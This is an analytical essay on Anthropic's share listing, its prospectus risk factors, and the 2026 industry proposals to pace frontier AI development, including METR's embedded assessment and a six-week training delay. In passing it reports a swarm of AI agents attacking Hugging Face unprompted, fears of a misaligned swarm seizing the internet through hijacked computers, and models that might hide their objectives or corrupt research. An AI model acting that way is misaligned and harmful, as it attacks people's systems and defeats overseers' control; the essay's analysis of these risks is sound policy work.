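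Anthropic writes that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophe involving AI. If an accident caused $500 billion of damage and Anthropic had $5 billion of cover, the victims would be more than $360 billion short even if the company also handed over the entire $131.7 billion it held in June. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the shares could become worthless, but shareholders can lose only what they paid for them. Everybody else would bear the rest of the loss, which would be the larger part.

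The political risks include the fight with the Pentagon and, Nolan reports, possible nationalisation. Anthropic also warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". The danger of a backlash was real by then, since lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress.

In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order didn't bind Anthropic, but the company replaced many uses of "AI" with "SI" in the 10 November version, as 梁 noticed, though it missed quite a few. This small change suggests the company was being careful in its dealings with Washington.

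### "Closing the loop"

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop"), in which AI builds more capable AI with less and less human work. In his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

The passages Nolan quotes support the first part reasonably well, since a company whose models do a growing share of its coding and research has already partly automated the work of improving them. But the passages appear as warnings, and Anthropic also lists recursive self-improvement among the safety risks. There is still a clear business reason to pursue it. If an agent can do the work of an AI researcher, its developer will be the first to profit from it, and a rival with the same agent will improve just as fast.

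The second part is harder to weigh because companies put such statements in their risk factors, where lawyers routinely write that the business will suffer if it fails to hire well, keep its suppliers or develop new products. A warning there that Anthropic could fall behind without self-improving AI would show that the company considers the capability important, but it would be much weaker evidence that everything else in its plans depends on it.

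Even the cautious reading creates a problem for the safety mission. Anthropic tells investors that its models could corrupt its research if they are misaligned, and the competition it describes gives it a reason to let them do more of that research. Investors can weigh this risk with others and buy fewer shares, but the public cannot reduce its exposure that way.

### What a warning commits Anthropic to

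The risk factors inform investors and help protect the company from their lawsuits. An investor who has read that Claude might hide its objectives can't easily sue over non-disclosure if Claude later does so. But the warning doesn't commit Anthropic to preventing this or to withdrawing the model from sale. The company can disclose a risk in a prospectus and then take it without contradicting what it told investors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, even with the exceptions it has acquired, does set out what the company should do about a danger.

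Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the filing covers harms only when they could become costs to Anthropic. The filing's 69,800 words on risk mention overreliance on AI once and never mention the loss of skills that can follow. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which the company would say who checks its AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to issue a periodic statement about the people they affect, but Anthropic's disclosures under that rule describe its efforts more than the results.

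Candour also has drawbacks for Anthropic. It rightly warns investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". If criminals used Claude to shut down a hospital network, the hospital's lawyers would quote the S-1 to show that Anthropic had foreseen such an attack. A company that had said less would be harder to sue. Anthropic's financial disclosures also help competitors, who can now see how little of each dollar it spends on computing. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its own prices accordingly.

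It is unclear how much the warnings lowered the price of Anthropic's shares in the offering. The company expected to sell them for $70 to $78 and sold them for $83. Investors had earlier talked of a $2 trillion valuation, but slower growth in the third quarter and a falling market explain the lower figure at least as well as fear of extinction does. The law also left Anthropic little choice about disclosing the main dangers, though it had more freedom in how vividly to describe them. Mowshowitz thought the company had used that freedom to sound ordinary.

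### Answering to the market

Anthropic listed its shares at a bad time for the stock market. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% amid doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day they closed at $88.91, a fifth below the first day's opening price.

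A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and its shares may fall if those results disappoint investors. Suppose investors expect $20 billion of sales and Anthropic sells $19 billion because it held a model back for safety tests. If the shares fell by 10% in response, Anthropic would lose about $130 billion of market value over $1 billion of delayed revenue. Some of that fall would be rational, since customers who leave for a rival may not return. Parekh notes that Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly by a lot, so investors may soon be watching for bad news even without a safety delay.

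The founders' majority on general votes lets them withstand such a fall. It also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. A low share price would still hurt Anthropic, because it pays its staff partly in shares and would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

Anthropic may well need more money. Parekh counted about $800 billion in computing commitments in the October filing, including $161 billion for leases on Google's chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts the total at $900.9 billion at the time of the listing. Anthropic's cash in June and the proceeds of the offering total $213 billion, less than a quarter of the larger figure. Customers or new investors will have to provide the rest, and no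 voting arrangement can make them do so.

Employees can now see the price of their shares every day, and the prospectus sets out when they can sell. Until they sell, any delay that lowers the share price also reduces their savings. Once they have sold, the money may instead make it easier for them to object. A researcher who has sold enough shares to live on has much less to lose by resigning over a safety decision, or criticising it in public, than someone whose wealth is still tied up in the company.

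Listing on a stock exchange also makes false assurances riskier for a company. If Anthropic announces that it will keep a model private until certain safeguards work, then secretly releases it without them, and the shares collapse when this comes out, stockholders can sue for fraud. They would have to prove that the company knew its assurance was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Any compensation would go to the stockholders, not to people harmed by the model who owned no shares.

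## Calling for a slowdown while speeding up, June to December 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer. The share price rose, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

The delay followed six months in which the heads of the largest AI companies said, with growing urgency, that the technology was advancing too fast. They usually added that one company could achieve little by slowing down alone. That belief is commercially convenient because it allows a company to call for slower progress while selling at full speed until its rivals agree to slow down too.

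### The proposals

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June, described how much Claude was already contributing to its own improvement. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, though people still chose what to work on. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company warned that counting lines of code exaggerates the gain.

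Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported this as a call for an industry-wide pause, which is less conditional than the original wording. Favaro and Clark argued that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" because it changes who is in front without giving the rest of society a way to decide what should happen next.

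OpenAI published its own plan, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026), on 8 June. The Decoder reported that the plan called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. The plan also softened OpenAI's October 2025 goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI now expected AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then, alongside people.

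Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

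In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Developers had earlier justified hurrying with a similar argument, that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. If that argument is right, now is the time to use the extra year.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competitors who jointly hold back their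 products can break antitrust law.

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed that AI development should be slower. They took nine hours to agree, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Agreeing did not require them to give anything up that day.

Jensen Huang has long argued for developing AI quickly. His company, Nvidia, supplies most of the chips for training AI and would lose sales if its customers slowed down. In 2025 he argued that developers make AI safe by building it in the open, where many people can examine it. He has also argued that progress improves safety, because models that can reason and look things up make fewer mistakes. That argument holds for mistakes that become rarer as models improve, but it is much less reassuring about the agents that attacked Hugging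 Face, which were dangerous because they were good at hacking.

### Limits on prediction

In November OpenAI suggested a way to measure the pace. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Perplexity expresses loss as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 8 has as much uncertainty, on average, about the next piece of text as there would be in a choice among eight equally likely options.

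Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed common limits. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a matching standard. He acknowledged that publishing the figures helped competitors see how far OpenAI had progressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them despite this disadvantage.

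On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman set out the broader aim of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The two positions are compatible if the limits are well above the capabilities of today's models, in which case OpenAI could accept them without changing its plans for a while.

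Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but doubted that loss would work well as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

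Some data support that worry. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity, meaning they predicted text equally well, and found that newer ones were still more capable. At the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models. A cap on perplexity could therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the companies' private models.

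Also on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He announced that Anthropic would adopt two restraints without waiting for the law: the six-week delay and, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

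The table separates what each proposal asks of the industry from what its author does regardless of the others.

| Proposal | What all developers would do | What the author does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Slow down or pause, and let others verify it | Studies how to verify a pause |
| Amodei, September | Agree on safety standards and limits on the pace | Gives outside evaluators employee-like access |
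| OpenAI, November | Stay below shared limits until safeguards are ready | Published its record of pretraining loss |
| Amodei, 30 November | Obey a law with audits and a speed limit | Delays one training run and adopts the 14-day wait |
| Kaplan, December | Use shared measures of capability | Published Anthropic's loss curve |

Only Amodei's November measures slow their author down. The others provide information, which outsiders would need to check any later agreement.

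### When each company races

A simple game shows when a company is right to say it can't slow down alone. Two equally capable companies each choose whether to race or slow down. The invented payoffs stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, influence and avoiding a catastrophe.

| What the companies do | If a lead is worth the danger | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 8 each | 8 each |
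| One races, one slows down | 10 for the racer, 0 for the other | 6 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 3 each | 3 each |

If a lead is worth the danger, a company does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. Its payoff is 10 instead of 8 if the rival slows down, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 3, although each would get 8 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone can't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its own.

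If a lead isn't worth the danger, a company that trusts its rival to slow down will slow down too, since 8 is better than 6. It races only if it expects the rival to race. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. The companies can both slow down without a penalty for cheating, as long as each is confident that the other will.

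With these numbers, a company in a stag hunt should slow down only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. It is harder to be that sure with more rivals. If there are four, each 90% likely to slow down independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 66%, which is just high enough. At 85% each, the chance falls to 52%, and the company races even though it would gladly have slowed down with the others. Verification helps by making a company nearly certain whether its rivals are slowing down.

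In a prisoner's dilemma, verification has to catch cheating early enough for the other company to start racing again. Suppose a company gets 8 if it cooperates, 10 if it races secretly and nobody notices, and 3 if its rival finds out and responds. Cheating is then worse on average than cooperating if the chance of discovery is above about 29%. Inspections that found a secret training run only after the cheating company had won would deter nobody. Favaro and Clark pointed out that companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos.

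Anthropic's statements imply both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In June it described a prisoner's dilemma when it wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a company that carries on while others pause could take the lead. But it also expected to slow down if the others verifiably did, which makes sense only if it would rather cooperate than win, as in a stag hunt. Altman and Brockman also implied a stag hunt when they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

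Both companies may be sincere. If each would cooperate but thinks the other would cheat, both race, and verification would be more useful to them than any declaration. Their statements to investors fit the prisoner's dilemma better. In its 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic expected the leaders to become impossible to catch, which implies that a lead is very valuable. Huang in effect rejects both games, because he says the companies and the public do better when everyone races.

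A shared slowdown could also benefit the leading developer. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and everyone agrees to advance at half speed. The rival then needs six months to reach Anthropic's current level, so Anthropic can sell the better model for twice as long. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but argues that every part of the plan benefits his company. However, the leader would also wait longer for its own next product. A policy can also be good for the public even if it favours the company that proposed it.

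### Twice the earlier pace

On 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, METR published an estimate that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

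The estimate is uncertain and relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of capability. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, that would mean AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast.

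*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), contrasted the finding with Amodei's September appeal. The contrast is a little unfair, because most of the acceleration happened before he wrote the essay, and he gave it as his main reason for writing. But the finding does show that Anthropic had been rapidly accelerating AI development for most of a year, which is what he warned about.

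Anthropic was less forthcoming about the acceleration in public. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But under its safety policy, a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress is a sign of a highly capable model, and the public version would have led readers to think Anthropic was further from that point than it was.

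### Evaluators inside the company

METR's visit was an early example of the access Amodei had promised in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good safety reason, but a company protecting trade secrets would say the same thing. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

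Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He compares voluntary evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He argues that evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

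METR takes no payment for these assessments, which weakens the comparison with a paid auditor, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. It also published two unflattering reports within three weeks, just before Anthropic sold its shares. An evaluator that had given in to pressure would probably have waited until after the sale. Karpf's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish its findings but can't stop a training run. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, which would answer much of the objection if Congress also gave the evaluators power to demand evidence.

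### The model that has to wait until January

Amodei explained the November delay in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security for the model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The company didn't yet meet the new standard, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said no accident or security breach had prompted the decision.

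News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training. The passage about the six weeks is about training. Delaying training does more for safety than delaying release, because once a model exists it can be stolen or misbehave inside the company before any customer uses it.

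Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The best American models are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay could use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. The delay looks smaller when measured against METR's estimate. If Anthropic improves its models at twice the old rate, it normally makes 104 weeks' worth of progress at that old rate in a year, and would still make 92 weeks' worth in a year with a complete six-week stop. To return to the old pace through stops alone, it would have to stop improving its models for half of every year. During this six-week delay, its researchers can also continue with other work.

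The 14-day rule has little effect at present but could matter more if recursive self-improvement speeds up, because a fixed delay lengthens a short cycle proportionally more. If Anthropic builds an improved model every 90 days and each one helps to build the next, the wait makes the cycle 104 days long, or 16% longer. If AI shortened the cycle to 10 days, the wait would more than double it.

Anthropic may recover some of the cost, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers, which reduces its need to rent more at short notice. The rise in its share price suggests that investors either expected the delay to cost little or valued the reputation it would bring, though share prices move for many reasons. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment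 and safety. Moving them could cost the company more than the six-week delay.

The delay weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic held back a training run for six weeks without any agreement, in a close race and around the time it listed its shares, and investors didn't punish it. This doesn't prove that it could have waited six months, but it does show that one company can delay longer than the companies had usually implied when they argued that they could hardly slow down at all.

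### Whether success buys influence over the law

If a developer can't slow the industry by example, its commercial success might still help it win laws that do. An early test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and undergo audits. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules; Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a year earlier. Newsom vetoed the bill.

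Anthropic was then a much smaller business than Google or Meta, but it still got the bill changed. Its influence seems to have come more from its expertise and its willingness to support some regulation than from its sales, and it used that influence partly to weaken the bill. The richest companies opposed even the weaker version, and Newsom vetoed it as they wanted, although he gave his own reasons.

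In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or testing agreements with the federal government. By June 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position. Its blueprint for a federal law would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into national law, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology describes as "reverse federalism". OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop".

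Political spending by people connected with OpenAI partly conflicts with the company's policy proposals. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that favours industry-friendly AI policy, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was widely seen as a force behind it. Investors and executives had pledged more than $100 million to the committee when it began in 2025. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI later proposed to copy nationally. The contradiction is less stark because Brockman's donations were his own and New York's governor had obtained a milder version of the act by the time of OpenAI's proposal. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Fortune that OpenAI's policy ideas had improved, but he cited the committee as a reason for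 doubt.

Meta set up political committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. That was a fifth of Leading the Future's initial pledges and less than Anthropic's revenue from three hours of the third quarter. Commercial success pays for this kind of influence, but the same boom has enriched the people who are spending more against regulation. Anthropic's success helps regulation only if it adds more to the side that favours regulation than the industry's growth adds to the side that opposes it.

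Anthropic's draft of a federal law drew protests from safety advocates when it leaked in October. A weak federal law can do harm if it prevents states from passing stronger ones. In November, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. These positions expose Anthropic to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, which a company seeking one convenient national rule would try to avoid.

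The best evidence that a leading developer can influence the others comes from the autumn of 2026. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Thousands of people signed it, including Musk, who founded xAI the same year, but no leading developer paused. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, three leaders of rival companies agreed with him the same day, and a White House accord later recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The Hugging Face attack had already changed people's minds by then, so the response wasn't due to Anthropic alone. The accord also left companies largely to police themselves, as the Trump administration had encouraged.

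### The case for stopping

Isaac reported that an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns days before the September essay, and Nolan described mounting criticism from safety researchers who had once been the company's closest allies. Their most sweeping objection is that even careful companies shouldn't build such systems, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

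Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line. Training rewards good behaviour, but it doesn't let anyone choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. Goals that look harmless in a weak system could lead a much stronger one to act against people, and nobody would get a second attempt after losing control. If so, a careful company would produce the same disaster as a careless one, and neither would gain anything by winning the race. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop all developers. On their view, a developer that helps to build such a system to gain influence over its safety would not prevent the disaster.

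Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He believes that careful training, strong safeguards and a willingness to hold models back can make the danger very small. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian government might build the technology first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Anthropic's 2023 principle of allowing for the worst case, and METR's doubts about whether the company can rule out misalignment, raise the question of what evidence would persuade Amodei to stop.

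Mowshowitz's own objection requires less certainty about doom. He thinks that by competing for first place, Anthropic encourages its rivals to build superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that the safety standard it sets is far too low to justify this. Amodei accepts part of the objection, writing that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company that isn't in the lead can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully.

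Amodei's main example of Anthropic's influence comes from recruiting. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. Even if every answer is honest, Anthropic only needs to be an attractive place to work, which doesn't require having the best model. Amodei has not estimated how much influence the company would lose in second place, or how much its lead speeds up everyone else.
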